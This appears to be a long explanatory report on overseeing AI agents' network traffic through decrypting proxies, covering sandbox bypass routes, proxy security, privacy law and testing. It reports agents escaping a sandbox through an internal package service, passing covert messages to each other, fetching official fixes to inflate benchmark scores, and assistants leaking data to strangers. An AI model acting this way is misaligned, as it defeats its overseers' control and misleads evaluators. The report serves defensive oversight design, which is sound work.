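Many command-line tools and programming libraries have a setting that turns off certificate checks. Turning them off may do little immediate harm if the proxy runs on the same machine and is the program's only route to the network, because the proxy still checks the site's identity. But if the setting remains in a project's files or in a shared sandbox image, nothing checks the site's identity when someone later runs the code without the proxy. A developer could leave the setting behind, and so could an agent that treats the certificate error as an ordinary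 bug. None of the studies of interception measured how often either happens, so an overseer would have to search the company's own repositories and transcripts to find out.

Another shortcut is to run the program outside the sandbox. Claude Code allows this in two ways. When a command fails in the sandbox, Claude may decide to retry it outside. As Anthropic explains, who approves the retry depends on the session:

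| Session or rule | What happens to the retry |
|---|---|
| Manual mode, or the mode that accepts file edits | The user gets a prompt that labels the command as unsandboxed |
| Auto mode | A classifier model reviews the command |
| The mode that never asks | Claude Code refuses it |
| The mode that skips permission prompts | It runs without a prompt |
| A standing rule that allows the command | It runs without a prompt |

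The last row is easy to overlook. A user who allows every curl command, perhaps to avoid constant prompts, has also approved curl outside the sandbox. The user can override this by adding a rule that requires a prompt for every retry.

The second way is a list of excluded commands, which Claude Code usually runs outside the sandbox, with "no filesystem restrictions and no network proxy", as Anthropic puts it. A listed command still runs in the sandbox if, for example, it redirects its output to a file or shares a line with an unlisted command. Anthropic recommends the list for tools that can't work in the sandbox and that the user trusts with full access, and warns that a broad entry may let Claude run its own code outside the sandbox.

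A certificate error can therefore make the overseer lose much more than the content of one message. If someone moves GitHub's client out of the sandbox to avoid the error, its connections bypass the allowlist and don't appear in the proxy's log. A proxy that didn't decrypt anything would have given the overseer more control over that program.

An administrator can prevent most of this. A strict setting turns off the retries, although excluded commands can still run outside the sandbox. If the administrator turns off retries in the organisation's managed settings, Claude Code also ignores any exclusions in a repository's own files. Programs that can't work with the proxy will then fail, and the overseer has to decide whether to exempt each one from decryption. That is usually better than exempting it from the whole sandbox, because the allowlist still applies.

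### One proxy with the keys, passwords and messages

Even a proxy that implements TLS correctly is a valuable target. It may hold the CA's private key, the real credentials that it inserts into requests, and the decrypted content of everything that passes through it. An attacker would otherwise have to collect these separately.

Moving credentials from the agents to a proxy is still often a good trade. Suppose $n$ agents each hold one credential, an attacker has a probability $q$ of taking over any given agent's sandbox in a year, and a probability $r$ of taking over a shared proxy. The expected number of stolen credentials is

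$$nq \ \text{ without the proxy, and } \ nr \ \text{ with it.}$$

If there are 100 agents, $q$ is 5% and $r$ is 1%, the average loss falls from five credentials a year to one. These probabilities are invented, but agents read untrusted web pages all day, so $q$ may well be larger than $r$. But a break-in at the proxy exposes all 100 credentials at once, and may also expose months of messages if the proxy stores them.

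Attackers can also target the proxy through the traffic it inspects, so it has to handle hostile content safely. Durumeric and colleagues note that researchers disclosed ten vulnerabilities in Avast's antivirus software within eight months. One let an attacker use a specially made certificate to run commands on the user's machine.

Interception keys have leaked. Superfish, advertising software that came with some Lenovo laptops, intercepted web traffic to insert ads, and the private key of its certificate authority (CA) became public. So did the keys of two CAs that Dell had installed on its computers. Anyone with one of these keys could impersonate websites to the affected machines. In one test, Durumeric and colleagues checked whether products accepted certificates signed with these keys, and gave an F to any that did.

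The most relevant recent case is LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that forwards agents' requests to many model providers. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of its package, which searched the machines that installed them for passwords, access tokens and keys. The attack didn't result from decryption, since a gateway like LiteLLM doesn't need to intercept TLS. Attackers have done the same to packages unrelated to AI, but a gateway is an especially rewarding target because a company may keep its keys for every model provider there. A decrypting proxy would be a similarly rewarding target.

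The agents may attack the proxy too, as in the OpenAI incident, where they used an internal package service to reach the internet. A proxy necessarily has more network access than the agents behind it, and every agent can send it messages.

Durumeric and colleagues advised antivirus makers to reconsider whether to intercept traffic at all, because software on the user's machine can already read files and the browser's memory. The same argument applies to an overseer who can capture content on the agent's machine, because capturing it there doesn't require a certificate authority that can impersonate every website.

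### A separate proxy for each sandbox

Supporters of inspection reply that most of this evidence concerns a different kind of device. A company appliance from 2016 handled the traffic of hundreds of people, including their banking and private email, and often ran for years without an update. An agent sandbox can have its own small proxy, with a new CA that only the programs in that sandbox trust. When the task ends, the overseer deletes the proxy, the CA and the sandbox.

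This design avoids some of the old problems completely and makes others smaller:

| Problem | Shared company appliance | Separate proxy for each sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Every installation has the same CA key | Affects every customer who keeps the key | Doesn't arise if the proxy creates a new key each time |
| An attacker steals the CA key | Can impersonate sites to every machine that trusts it | Can impersonate sites only to one sandbox, until the task ends |
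| An attacker takes over the proxy | Can read everyone's traffic and stored credentials | Can read one agent's traffic and credentials |
| The proxy uses weak ciphers | Common in 2016 | Unlikely with a current TLS library |
| The proxy fails to check certificates | Endangers every user | Endangers one agent's connections, but the same bug may be in every sandbox |

The reply is strong about the damage from a single break-in. In the earlier example, an attacker who took over one of 100 separate proxies would get one credential instead of 100. A short allowlist also helps, because the proxy then connects to only a few sites, most of them run by large companies with modern TLS.

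The proxies in agent sandboxes may not work correctly, because their makers have to solve the same problems that many security companies failed to solve. A proxy on the user's machine also has some problems of its own. In *Killed by Proxy* (2016), de Carné de Carnavalet and Mannan point out that such a proxy may trust its own certificate authority (CA) when checking outside websites. Anyone who obtained the CA's private key could then impersonate websites to the proxy as well as to the programs behind it. Waked and colleagues found the same fault in four of the company appliances they tested.

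The benefits also depend on limiting trust in the proxy's CA to the sandbox. If a Codex user makes the whole operating system trust it, perhaps to stop certificate errors, anyone who stole its private key could impersonate sites to other programs on the machine, possibly including the user's browser. Installing the certificate in the sandbox, as Nous Research does, is safer in this respect.

Some companies will prefer a shared service anyway, as Reflection did when it trained its model. Its sandboxes contained training tasks, so a break-in would probably have exposed less than one at a company whose agents handle customer records. Such a company could still run separate decryption proxies and send only their logs to a central store, which would hold neither the CA keys nor the credentials.

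## Whose content is read

An agent's traffic carries other people's private correspondence, though the agent has none of its own. The upload to jdoe42's repository, for instance, contains details of customers who have probably never heard of the agent or the proxy that could read its traffic. How far decryption intrudes on people varies widely between agents, depending on whose information passes through the proxy, whether those people agreed, and who can open what the proxy stores.

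### Three agents and the people in their traffic

Decryption would do almost no harm to anyone's privacy if researchers were testing a coding agent in a sealed environment, with no private accounts and an invented customer list. The agent's traffic would consist of code, package downloads and calls to the model. The only real people it identified would likely be open-source developers, whose names and email addresses appear in the history of public projects. The researchers would know what the proxy records because they set it up, and only they and whoever runs the proxy could read the logs.

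That changes if someone copies real customer records into the test to make it more realistic, or if the environment turns out not to be sealed. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the records of their work also covered Hugging Face's systems, and more people read them, including METR's investigators.

An employee's AI assistant with access to mail is a harder case. If the employee asks why a customer is unhappy, the assistant might search the mailbox and include a dozen messages in its next call to the model. Some would be from the customer and some from colleagues, and one might be from the employee's doctor. The employee may have agreed to use the assistant, but the people who wrote the messages haven't agreed to anything. If a proxy decrypts and stores the call, the employer's security team, and perhaps the proxy's maker, can read all the messages. The model provider receives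 them whether or not a proxy decrypts the call.

The employee's own prompts are also sensitive. They may show that the employee needed help with a simple task, or wanted advice on complaining about a manager. A company that keeps a log to supervise the agent can easily use it to supervise the employee too.

A consumer's personal agent with connected accounts may handle the most private material, such as bank balances, medical appointments and family chats. The overseer is usually the company that supplies the agent, and its staff may be able to read the logs when they investigate misuse. The user's consent is more meaningful than an employee's because the user accepted the company's terms and can stop using the product, but the relatives in a family chat had no such choice.

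If the same person uses the personal agent on a work laptop, the employer's proxy may decrypt traffic to their private accounts. The leading European case on workplace monitoring involved a similar situation.

### The Bărbulescu case

Bogdan Bărbulescu was a sales engineer in Bucharest. He created a Yahoo Messenger account at his employer's request to answer customers' questions. The company banned personal use of its equipment. In July 2007 it recorded his messages for nine days. When he said he had used the account only for work, the company confronted him with 45 pages of messages to his brother and his fiancée. Some were intimate, and five came from his personal account. The company dismissed him, and the Romanian courts upheld the dismissal.

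In its final judgment in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had failed to protect Bărbulescu's private life and correspondence, reversing an earlier decision by a smaller panel. Bărbulescu knew about his employer's ban on personal use, but the Court held that "an employer's instructions cannot reduce private social life in the workplace to zero". Telling employees to use their assistants only for work therefore doesn't settle whether an overseer may read the content.

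The Court listed six factors that national authorities should consider. The last column below applies them to a case the Court did not discuss, a proxy that decrypts an assistant's traffic.

| Factor | Bărbulescu's case | What it would mean for an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice in advance | The company apparently didn't tell him that it might read his messages | Tell employees beforehand that the proxy reads what the assistant sends and receives |
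| Extent of the monitoring | The company recorded all his messages and printed them | Decrypt only some destinations, and let few people see the results |
| Legitimate reasons | The Romanian courts mentioned only theoretical risks | Name a specific risk that this assistant creates |
| Less intrusive methods | The courts didn't properly examine any | Explain why an allowlist isn't enough |
| Consequences for the employee | He lost his job | Use the findings to correct the agent, and not to rate the employee |
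| Safeguards | The courts never established when the company first read the messages | Control and record who opens stored content |

The Court distinguished monitoring the flow of communications from reading their content, and said that reading content needs a weightier justification. This distinction supports starting with destination records, although these can also expose private facts. It doesn't clearly favour transcripts over interception, because a transcript of the assistant's work contains the same private mail, though it leaves out the employee's other browsing.

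An overseer of agents may find it easier to justify monitoring than Bărbulescu's employer did. The Romanian courts had mentioned damage to computer systems and the disclosure of trade secrets, but nobody suggested that Bărbulescu had exposed the company to either. Researchers have repeatedly shown that hidden instructions can make agents send files to strangers. A court might still want evidence that this risk applies to the agent being monitored.

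### What European regulators say about decryption

The Article 29 Working Party, which represented the EU's data-protection authorities, discussed TLS interception in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work. In its example, an employer wants to decrypt traffic to detect anything malicious. The Working Party considered it disproportionate to monitor everything employees do online, and advised the employer to look for less invasive methods first. If some interception is strictly necessary, the device that intercepts traffic should block suspicious traffic without keeping a permanent log of employees' activity. The employer can also set the device to store data only when it detects an incident.

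The Working Party preferred preventing misuse to detecting it. It said that an employer who can prevent misuse by blocking certain websites should do that instead of monitoring all communications. By the same reasoning, the overseer of an agent should try a short allowlist before decrypting any traffic.

Employers also can't rely much on consent. The Working Party pointed out that employees are seldom free to refuse, and that leaving a default setting unchanged doesn't count as agreement. Employers usually have to rely on "legitimate interest" instead, a legal ground that requires them to weigh their needs against employees' rights.

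The opinion also covers DLP tools. A false alarm can lead someone to open a legitimate private email, so the Working Party recommended warning the sender before a suspicious message goes out and letting them cancel it. When an agent is the sender, the warning has to reach the employee, who may otherwise never learn that the tool flagged their mail.

More recent guidance comes from France's data-protection regulator. CNIL's *Recommandation sur le déploiement d’un serveur mandataire web filtrant* (2026), adopted in January, concerns proxies that filter the web traffic of employees, contractors and visitors. It isn't binding, but it gives employers detailed advice:

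- Exempt sites that pose no specific risk from decryption, such as those of banks, health services and public authorities.
- Discard the content of requests unless the proxy finds something malicious in it.
- Keep access logs for six months to a year, and justify any longer period in writing.
- Inform each user individually, including about which kinds of site are exempt.
- Let only authorised administrators open the logs, and have them sign a confidentiality clause.

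CNIL warns that a full web address, which decryption reveals, can itself contain personal data. It also recommends a formal privacy assessment if at least two of four conditions apply: sensitive data, large-scale collection, vulnerable people and systematic monitoring. Employees can count as vulnerable because their employer has power over them. A proxy that decrypts traffic from all of a company's mail assistants could meet all four conditions.

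The GDPR, the EU's general data-protection law, requires employers to keep personal data secure. CNIL says that this duty alone shouldn't create a legal obligation to install a filtering proxy, though some employers might claim that it forces them to decrypt traffic.

The French recommendation covers protection against malicious pages and downloads. It excludes DLP tools and the analysis of outgoing traffic, which is the use that matters most to many overseers of agents. In a summary of its public consultation, CNIL (2026) also excludes tools that detect threats on users' machines. An employer that wants to search an agent's uploads for leaks will find more relevant advice in the 2017 opinion.

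Neither regulator's text mentions AI agents, so an overseer has to reason from rules about people's browsing and email. The GDPR may also change. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026), proposed amendments were still going through the legislative process on 1 July, after disagreement among governments delayed a vote.

### Consent under US wiretap law

US federal law gives consent much more weight. Under the U.S. Code's *Interception and disclosure of wire, oral, or electronic communications prohibited* (2023), intentionally intercepting an electronic communication is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. But a private party may intercept one if it takes part in the communication or if one participant has agreed beforehand. This exception doesn't apply if the party intercepts the communication in order to commit a crime or a tort (a wrong that someone can sue over).

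If an employee agrees in advance to have their assistant's traffic decrypted, the decryption may therefore be lawful under this statute, even if the people who wrote to the employee never agreed. Some US states, including California, are stricter than federal law and require everyone involved to consent. In Europe, the employee's agreement would carry little legal weight.

With the sealed coding agent, the company could argue that it needs nobody's consent because it is a party to the communication. It runs the agent, which contacts other machines on its behalf. The statute does not mention software agents, so this is an inference from its wording. The argument is weaker for an assistant that acts for an employee, and weaker still for one that uses the employee's private accounts.

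The statute also lets a company that provides a communication service intercept messages when necessary to run the service or protect its own rights or property. An employer that operates its own mail system might rely on this exception, but it doesn't clearly cover every message an assistant sends to someone else's website. A separate exception, in the statute's definitions, covers certain telephone and telegraph equipment used in the ordinary course of business. That exception doesn't fit a decrypting proxy well, so advance consent is probably a safer legal basis for inspection.

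Like the European Court, the U.S. Code treats the fact of a communication differently from its content. To protect itself or its users from fraud, unlawful use or abuse, a service provider may record that a communication began or ended. A destination log keeps a similar record.

### Duties to keep records

Other laws lead overseers to keep more records. The EU's AI Act requires records of "high-risk" AI systems, which include those used to screen job applicants and some products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. Most coding agents would not be in this category, but a mail assistant could be if the company also used it to rank applicants.

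Three articles matter most here:

| Article | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Makers of the system | The system must be able to record events automatically |
| 19 | Makers of the system | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Organisations that use the system | Monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

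None of these articles mentions network traffic. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the logs to help people identify risks, follow the system's performance after its release, and monitor its operation. It lists specific contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The law does not prescribe a format for the logs, according to Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging*.

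A company could try to meet these requirements with transcripts and tool logs, without decrypting anything. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that inputs, outputs and tool calls are not enough, because many failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what. But the missing records it describes concern how people and AI systems work together, and a proxy is a poor place to collect them.

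Privacy law can also override the duty to keep logs. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the six-month minimum "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, particularly data-protection law. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* reproduces a similar condition for the makers of AI systems. A company could keep a log of events for six months and delete message bodies much sooner, which would also fit the French advice.

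Article 26 also requires an employer to tell workers before it uses a high-risk system at their workplace. That notice concerns the AI system, so an employer that decrypts the system's traffic would also have to explain the decryption.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. An agent that gets a new model every few months might count as significantly changed sooner than its owner expects.

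The same regulation includes "Agentic AI" in a list of technologies that helps define what each body certifying high-risk systems may certify. The entry doesn't require anyone to log an agent's traffic.

### Safeguards and their limits

Exempting health and banking sites from inspection works fairly well for a person with a browser. The proxy relays the connection to the bank without reading it, and a bank statement appears only on the person's screen. But an agent usually sends what it reads to its model, so the proxy would decrypt the same statement when the agent sends it to the model provider. To protect the statement, the overseer would have to exempt the model provider too, or at least discard the content of calls to it.

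Exemptions work even less well for a mail assistant, because one mailbox contains content from every category. They are mostly unnecessary for a coding agent. It has no reason to visit a bank's website, so the overseer can block the site instead of exempting it.

Redaction removes private values before the proxy stores a message. It depends on the same kind of detection as a DLP tool, which often misses values that are sensitive because of their meaning. A redacted log could still contain the employee's medical problem or a colleague's complaint. The proxy also has to read the whole message before redacting it, so redaction protects people from later readers of the log but not from someone who takes over the proxy.

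Redaction can also destroy evidence. If the proxy removed the customer list from the stored copy of the upload to jdoe42, an investigator would know that something private had left but not which file. The overseer could keep the file's HMAC, the kind of keyed code that AWS uses for signatures. If the list later turned up online, the overseer could recompute the code and check whether it matched, though only an exact copy would match. An ordinary hash would be less safe because someone who stole the log could recover a short value, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility.

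Short retention is simpler and more dependable. If a proxy stores the bodies of a million requests a day, a thief who copies the store gets about seven million bodies if they are kept for a week and about 180 million if they are kept for six months. But overseers may discover a problem only after the relevant records have been deleted. OpenAI didn't connect its agents to the Hugging Face attack until three months after the agents began writing files to the package service. A company that deleted everything after 30 days would have lost the early evidence. Keeping destinations and decisions for longer than message bodies is a reasonable compromise, though the content of old messages would still be lost.

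Another safeguard is to let reviewers open stored content only after an alarm. This protects more privacy when the detector gives fewer false alarms. With the DLP tool in the earlier example, about 99% of the messages that reviewers opened would be harmless, though that is still far better than letting them browse everything. A planted marker that gives almost no false alarms would intrude much less.

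If the proxy stores only the message that caused the alarm, investigators may lack its context, such as a hidden command that arrived earlier on another connection. The proxy could instead keep all traffic locked for about an hour and delete it unless an alarm occurs. The overseer would have to prevent people from opening the store out of curiosity, for example by requiring two people to approve each access and recording who approved it.

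Notifying employees is essential under both European sources, and it lets them keep private matters away from the assistant. It does little for the people who write to them, because a customer or relative has usually sent the message before learning that an agent will read it, and may never learn that a proxy could read it too.

### Whether agents' traffic deserves less protection

Supporters of inspection can argue that all of this borrows too much from the law on monitoring people. An agent has no family life to expose and no need for private conversation during working hours. Companies have long kept detailed logs of automated systems, and nobody thinks a payroll program has a right to keep its database queries confidential. Agents arguably need closer supervision than such programs because they choose their own actions, may obey a stranger's hidden instructions, and act too quickly for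 a person to watch each step. Someone has to be responsible for what agents do, and that person needs to know what they sent.

This argument is convincing for the sealed coding agent, whose overseer can read nearly everything without learning about anyone's private life. It also justifies logging an agent's own choices, such as which tool it called and which account it uploaded to, in more detail than would be acceptable for an employee.

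But it doesn't justify reading whatever the agent carries. Privacy law protects the people in a message, and a doctor's email is just as private when software opens it. Otherwise an employer could gain the right to read all its employees' mail by giving each of them an assistant. Agents' speed also weakens the case for inspection here, since an assistant may collect hundreds of private messages to answer one question, far more than the employee would have opened.

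The comparison with a payroll program fails for a similar reason. The company decides in advance which data that program handles, while a mailbox can contain anything. An overseer can make an assistant more like the payroll program by giving it a separate account and only the messages its task requires. The proxy and the agent then have less private material to read.

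## Choosing how much to inspect and testing the choice

An agent that can't open private mail can't leak it, and nobody has to read its traffic to make sure. An overseer should therefore cut down what the agent can reach before deciding what to decrypt. A sensible order is:

1. List every route by which data leaves the agent's machine.
2. Remove the routes that the task doesn't need.
3. Refuse every host that isn't on the allowlist.
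4. Store transcripts and logs where the agent can't change them.
5. Mark the approved hosts where the agent could upload a file or send a message.
6. Decrypt traffic to the marked hosts only, and judge each request by its method and path.
7. Scan message bodies only where someone has measured the detector's error rates.

Many overseers can stop early. If no approved host accepts uploads or messages from the agent, there is little reason to decrypt anything.

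### Listing and removing routes

The easiest way to make the list is to run the agent on typical tasks and log where it connects. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) describe a proxy with an audit mode that logs each request a proposed policy would refuse, but lets the request through. They used the proxy while training teams of agents on 147 sets of tasks. A trial run misses routes that the agent rarely uses, and it gives the agent an open network, so the overseer should use invented data. The list will still need corrections. OpenAI warns Codex users that finding the right domains may take trial and error.

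A company can shorten the list by replacing package sites with an internal mirror, its own copy of the public packages. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a network policy for Reflection's sandboxes that could send package requests to internal mirrors or saved snapshots. A mirror needs upkeep, and an old snapshot lacks recent security fixes. The mirror also has to be read-only for the agents. OpenAI's package service accepted writes, and the company's agents used it as a message board.

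Credentials should be as narrow as the service permits. A token that can write to one repository can do less damage if misused than one that can write to all of them. *Aegis OS* (2026), a design for running coding agents, explains that limiting a token to a hostname isn't enough, because on a site with many accounts the agent could use the token to publish the company's code somewhere public. Its proxy therefore inserts the real token only in requests to particular paths. That requires decryption, as credential substitution generally does, so an overseer should first check whether the service can issue a narrower token. The drawback of narrow tokens is that someone has to create and renew many more of them.

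### What refusing unknown hosts costs

Refusing unknown hosts makes some tasks harder, though probably less than developers fear. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models, each with its own agent program, on 89 command-line tasks. Under the strictest policy, a proxy allowed only 205 domains, most of the file system was read-only, and the agents had no administrator rights. The share of tasks solved fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across the 12 models, and the average cost of a task rose by 16% to 167%.

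Most of the loss came from removing the agents' administrator rights. On the 82 tasks that were still possible under the strictest policy, the agents succeeded 72.5% of the time with no restrictions and 66.9% when they lost only those rights. Adding the allowlist, read-only files and some further limits on privileges together lowered the rate by another 1.8 points, to 65.1%. The allowlist by itself made only one of the 89 tasks impossible, even though the benchmark's own solutions used 21 hosts that weren't on it. For the other tasks, the agents could get equivalent files from approved hosts.

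Agents kept trying after the proxy refused a connection. Runs that hit the network limit averaged 10.5 refusals, and each attempt uses time and tokens. The proxy in this experiment returned only an error. The one Zarov and colleagues describe also gives the reason, so tools fail at once instead of hanging.

An overseer can also let a person approve unknown hosts. *Tracekit Box* (2026), a system that runs agents in small virtual machines, doesn't look up an unlisted host's address until a person allows the host. This lets tasks continue that would otherwise fail, and it suits one developer with one agent. With hundreds of agents, the prompts would pile up and people would start approving them without reading them. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for company servers, suits large fleets better. Its sandboxes typically have no outside access, and a task that needs some must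 go through both an inspecting proxy and an approval step.

### Protecting the records

Transcripts are worth collecting whatever the overseer decides about decryption, but many agents leave them open to tampering. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four open-source personal assistants and tampered with the log files of three. They too recommend logs that accept only new entries, and advise logging selectively because the logs contain private data.

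The records can also sit on separate hardware. NVIDIA (2026) describes Sentry, a product that runs on its own processor inside the server and sits on the agent's only path to its model. A proxy there decrypts and checks the agent's requests, and the records stay on that processor even if an attacker takes over the rest of the machine. This separation is strong, but it requires NVIDIA's hardware, and the announcement gives no error rates for the AI models that classify the traffic. For most companies, a log server that the agents can't log in to would be enough.

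### Which approved hosts to decrypt

For each approved host, the overseer should ask who could receive what the agent sends there.

| Host | Who could receive the data | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only package mirror | Nobody outside the company | Log the connections |
| Model provider | The provider | Leave encrypted and keep the transcript |
| Documentation site with no user accounts | The site's operator | Log the connections and watch the amount sent |
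| codehost.example | Anyone with an account | Decrypt, and restrict methods and paths |
| Mail or chat service | Anyone with an address | Restrict recipients in the agent's mail tool, and decrypt if other programs can reach the service |

Exempting traffic to the model provider from inspection avoids a great deal of decryption and keeps the most private material away from the proxy. This exemption is reasonable only if the transcript is complete and no other program can use the same connection to send data out.

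On the marked hosts, rules about methods and paths come first because they are deterministic and don't require anyone to read a message. Zarov and colleagues use an ordered list of rules on host, path and method, with a final rule that refuses everything else. These rules face the usual objections to interception, and they also go out of date whenever a project moves or a site changes its addresses.

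Reading the text on the agent's machine avoids some of the objections to interception. *Connection Escrow* (2026) describes a system that holds a connection in the kernel until a separate verifier approves or rejects it. Like AgentSight, it copies the text at the program's TLS library, so nobody has to add a CA, but it also covers programs written in Go. If it finds no readable text, it refuses the connection. This is safer than letting unread traffic through, but a program with an unusual TLS library would stop working. The system also needs deep access to the machine, so it is unsuitable where a capable agent might take over the machine.

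### A fleet of 300 coding agents

All the numbers in this example are assumptions. A company runs 300 coding agents that together make 600,000 web requests a day, not counting calls to their models. Of these, 60,000 go to hosts that accept writes, such as codehost.example, and 3,000 of those write something. The company's DLP tool wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, and a person needs five minutes to check each alarm. The last column assumes that one write a week leaks something and that the tool catches it.

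| What the tool scans | Requests a day | False alarms a day | Time to check them | False alarms for each real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 600,000 | 600 | 50 hours | 4,200 |
| All requests to hosts that accept writes | 60,000 | 60 | 5 hours | 420 |
| Only the writes | 3,000 | 3 | 15 minutes | 21 |

Scanning everything would take six people working full time to find one leak a week among thousands of false alarms. Scanning only the writes would take one person 15 minutes a day and, under these assumptions, would catch the same leak.

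The fleet is busy, at 2,000 web requests per agent per day. In the recordings behind *TraceLab* (2026), a study of how people use coding agents, an average session contained just over nine user requests, and each took about 11 tool calls. That is roughly 100 tool calls a session, many of which don't use the network. An agent would need many sessions a day, or a lot of package installations, to make that many web requests. If the real number is lower, the figures in every row of the table fall together and the comparison between rows stays the same.

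It is less safe to assume that the false-alarm rate is the same for every kind of request. Writes contain more code and data than downloads do, so a scanner would probably flag a larger share of them. At 1%, there would be 30 false alarms a day, which would take two and a half hours to check. That is still manageable. The company can measure the rate before relying on the tool by running it on a day's worth of harmless writes, about 3,000. If none of them sets off an alarm, that is just enough to show that the rate is below 0.1%.

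The company also has to decide what counts as a write. Git uses POST for downloads as well as uploads, so a rule based only on the HTTP method would count many downloads as writes. The URL path differs between the two, so a rule that also checks the path can avoid this error.

Path rules should run before the scanner, so that the scanner only has to catch what the rules can't, such as a customer list in one of the company's own public repositories.

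A language model could review each write instead. At the price per decision that Joos and Pradel measured, 3,000 reviews a day would cost about $1.35. Each review would take about six seconds, which would delay each agent by about a minute a day. The company would still have to measure how often the model flags harmless writes.

#### What the narrowest choice misses

A read-only request can also carry data out. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents sometimes passed messages to one another this way. Scanning only writes would miss such a leak, and a rule that permits only reads would not stop it.

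A planted marker covers part of this gap with little extra work. The proxy already decrypts all 60,000 requests to the marked hosts to apply its path rules, so it can search them all for the marker. If one request in ten million triggers a false alarm, as assumed earlier, the company would see about two a year. The other 540,000 requests stay encrypted, so for those the company depends on the allowlist, the transcripts and limits on the amount of data sent.

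### A sealed evaluation of a highly capable model

Suppose researchers are testing whether a new model can break into computer systems. They use invented data, so they could read all its traffic without harming anyone's privacy. A false alarm does little harm, because they can pause the run and restart it. A decrypting proxy still should not be their main defence, although both facts favour inspecting everything.

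The model is skilled at the kind of attack that would defeat a proxy. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the July incident, and its agents still found previously unknown flaws in the one service they could reach. A decrypting proxy is another complicated program that reads whatever the agents send it. Giving the agents no route to the internet is safer.

OpenAI has since moved in this direction. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, technical controls now prohibit high-risk workloads from reaching the internet directly or through another system. These workloads may use only a service that supplies stored copies of web material, and only for specific workflows. One set of network controls sits at the sandbox and an independent set protects the wider cluster, so a single flaw shouldn't open a way out. OpenAI is also hardening or replacing the internal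 services the agents can still reach.

Inside such an environment, the researchers own every service the model connects to and can log the messages there. Decrypting traffic at a proxy would add little, except on a route they can't close. If such a route remains, they should inspect all the traffic on it.

Such a route can also spoil a test's results. Zarov and colleagues gave agents software bugs to fix and removed the official fixes from the copies of the projects. In one audit, agents fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Blocking the network completely wasn't always possible, because some tasks had to download software during setup. The researchers therefore used one network policy for setup and switched to a stricter one before the agent's first command, closing every connection still open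 under the old policy. They also had to block particular paths on package sites they otherwise allowed, because some of those sites offered the fixed version too.

### A personal assistant with access to private mail

A personal assistant has to write to other people, so it can send a bank statement to a stranger even if its allowlist contains only, say, a mail service, a calendar and a model provider. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, all four assistants messaged people they had no permission to contact and revealed one user's data to another. One of them, NemoClaw, did so despite a network filter that stopped it from fetching arbitrary web pages. The researchers gave each attack up to three tries, so the results show that these failures are possible but not how often they would occur.

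Method and path rules, which work well for the coding agents, don't help much here. A message to a colleague and one to a stranger may use the same method and path, with the recipient's address in the body. But the overseer can identify the recipient without a proxy, because the assistant's mail tool receives the address before sending anything. The tool can refuse addresses that aren't in the user's contacts, or ask the user first. Pirch and colleagues likewise suggest restricting which accounts an assistant may contact.

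This check works only if the assistant has no other way to send mail, and users may approve a bad request out of habit. It also can't stop the assistant from sending the wrong content to the intended recipient. A scanner might catch some of those mistakes, but much of a private mailbox is sensitive because of its meaning, and detectors are worst at recognizing that kind of content. To provide this modest protection, a proxy would hold the user's correspondence in readable form, and an employer would also have legal duties to meet.

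The assistant's records should be less detailed than the coding agent's. A log of recipients, times and tool calls is enough to answer most complaints. Any message bodies the provider keeps need the short retention and restricted access described earlier.

### Tests before the agent starts work

An overseer who chooses decryption should test the proxy before giving an agent real data. The overseer could copy the automatic checks that Davidovich and colleagues perform on their sandboxes before every run. Some confirm that each forbidden action fails, others test whether the restrictions can be bypassed, and the rest confirm that permitted actions still work. If any required check fails, the researchers discard the sandbox and start a new one.

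For a decrypting proxy, five tests matter most:

| Test | What to do | Result that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The proxy rejects invalid certificates | From the sandbox, connect to test sites whose certificates are expired, self-signed or made out to another name | Every connection fails with an error |
| Only the sandbox trusts the proxy's CA | Outside the sandbox, present a browser and some command-line tools with a certificate that the CA has signed | All of them reject it |
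| The agent can't reach the CA's private key | Search for the key with the agent's own permissions | The agent can't read, copy or use it |
| A planted marker raises an alarm | Send a file containing the marker to a test account on an approved host | An alarm that identifies the agent and the request |
| Someone reads the alarms | Repeat the marker test without warning, at night or on a weekend | A person investigates and can pause the agent within the agreed time |

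The first test follows US-CERT's advice. The overseer should repeat it with every program the agent uses, and check that a script receives an error rather than a warning page.

The overseer can reduce the damage from a stolen key by limiting what the CA may sign. The NSA's advice, quoted by the certificate company PKI Solutions, is that the CA should issue only certificates for TLS servers, which prevents a thief from using the key to sign software. The CA should also carry name constraints, which restrict the sites it can issue certificates for. In the fleet example, the constraints could allow only codehost.example and the few other marked hosts. A thief could not then use the key to impersonate the model provider, provided that the agent's programs enforce the constraints, which is worth testing too. PKI Solutions warns that the NSA's advice may be difficult to follow, and that inspection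 appliances often keep the key in software instead of in specially protected hardware.

Overseers are more likely to skip the last test than any other. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) recounts that the June alert reached OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue. The test should therefore measure whether the person on call has the authority to pause an agent and uses it when the cause of an alert is unclear.

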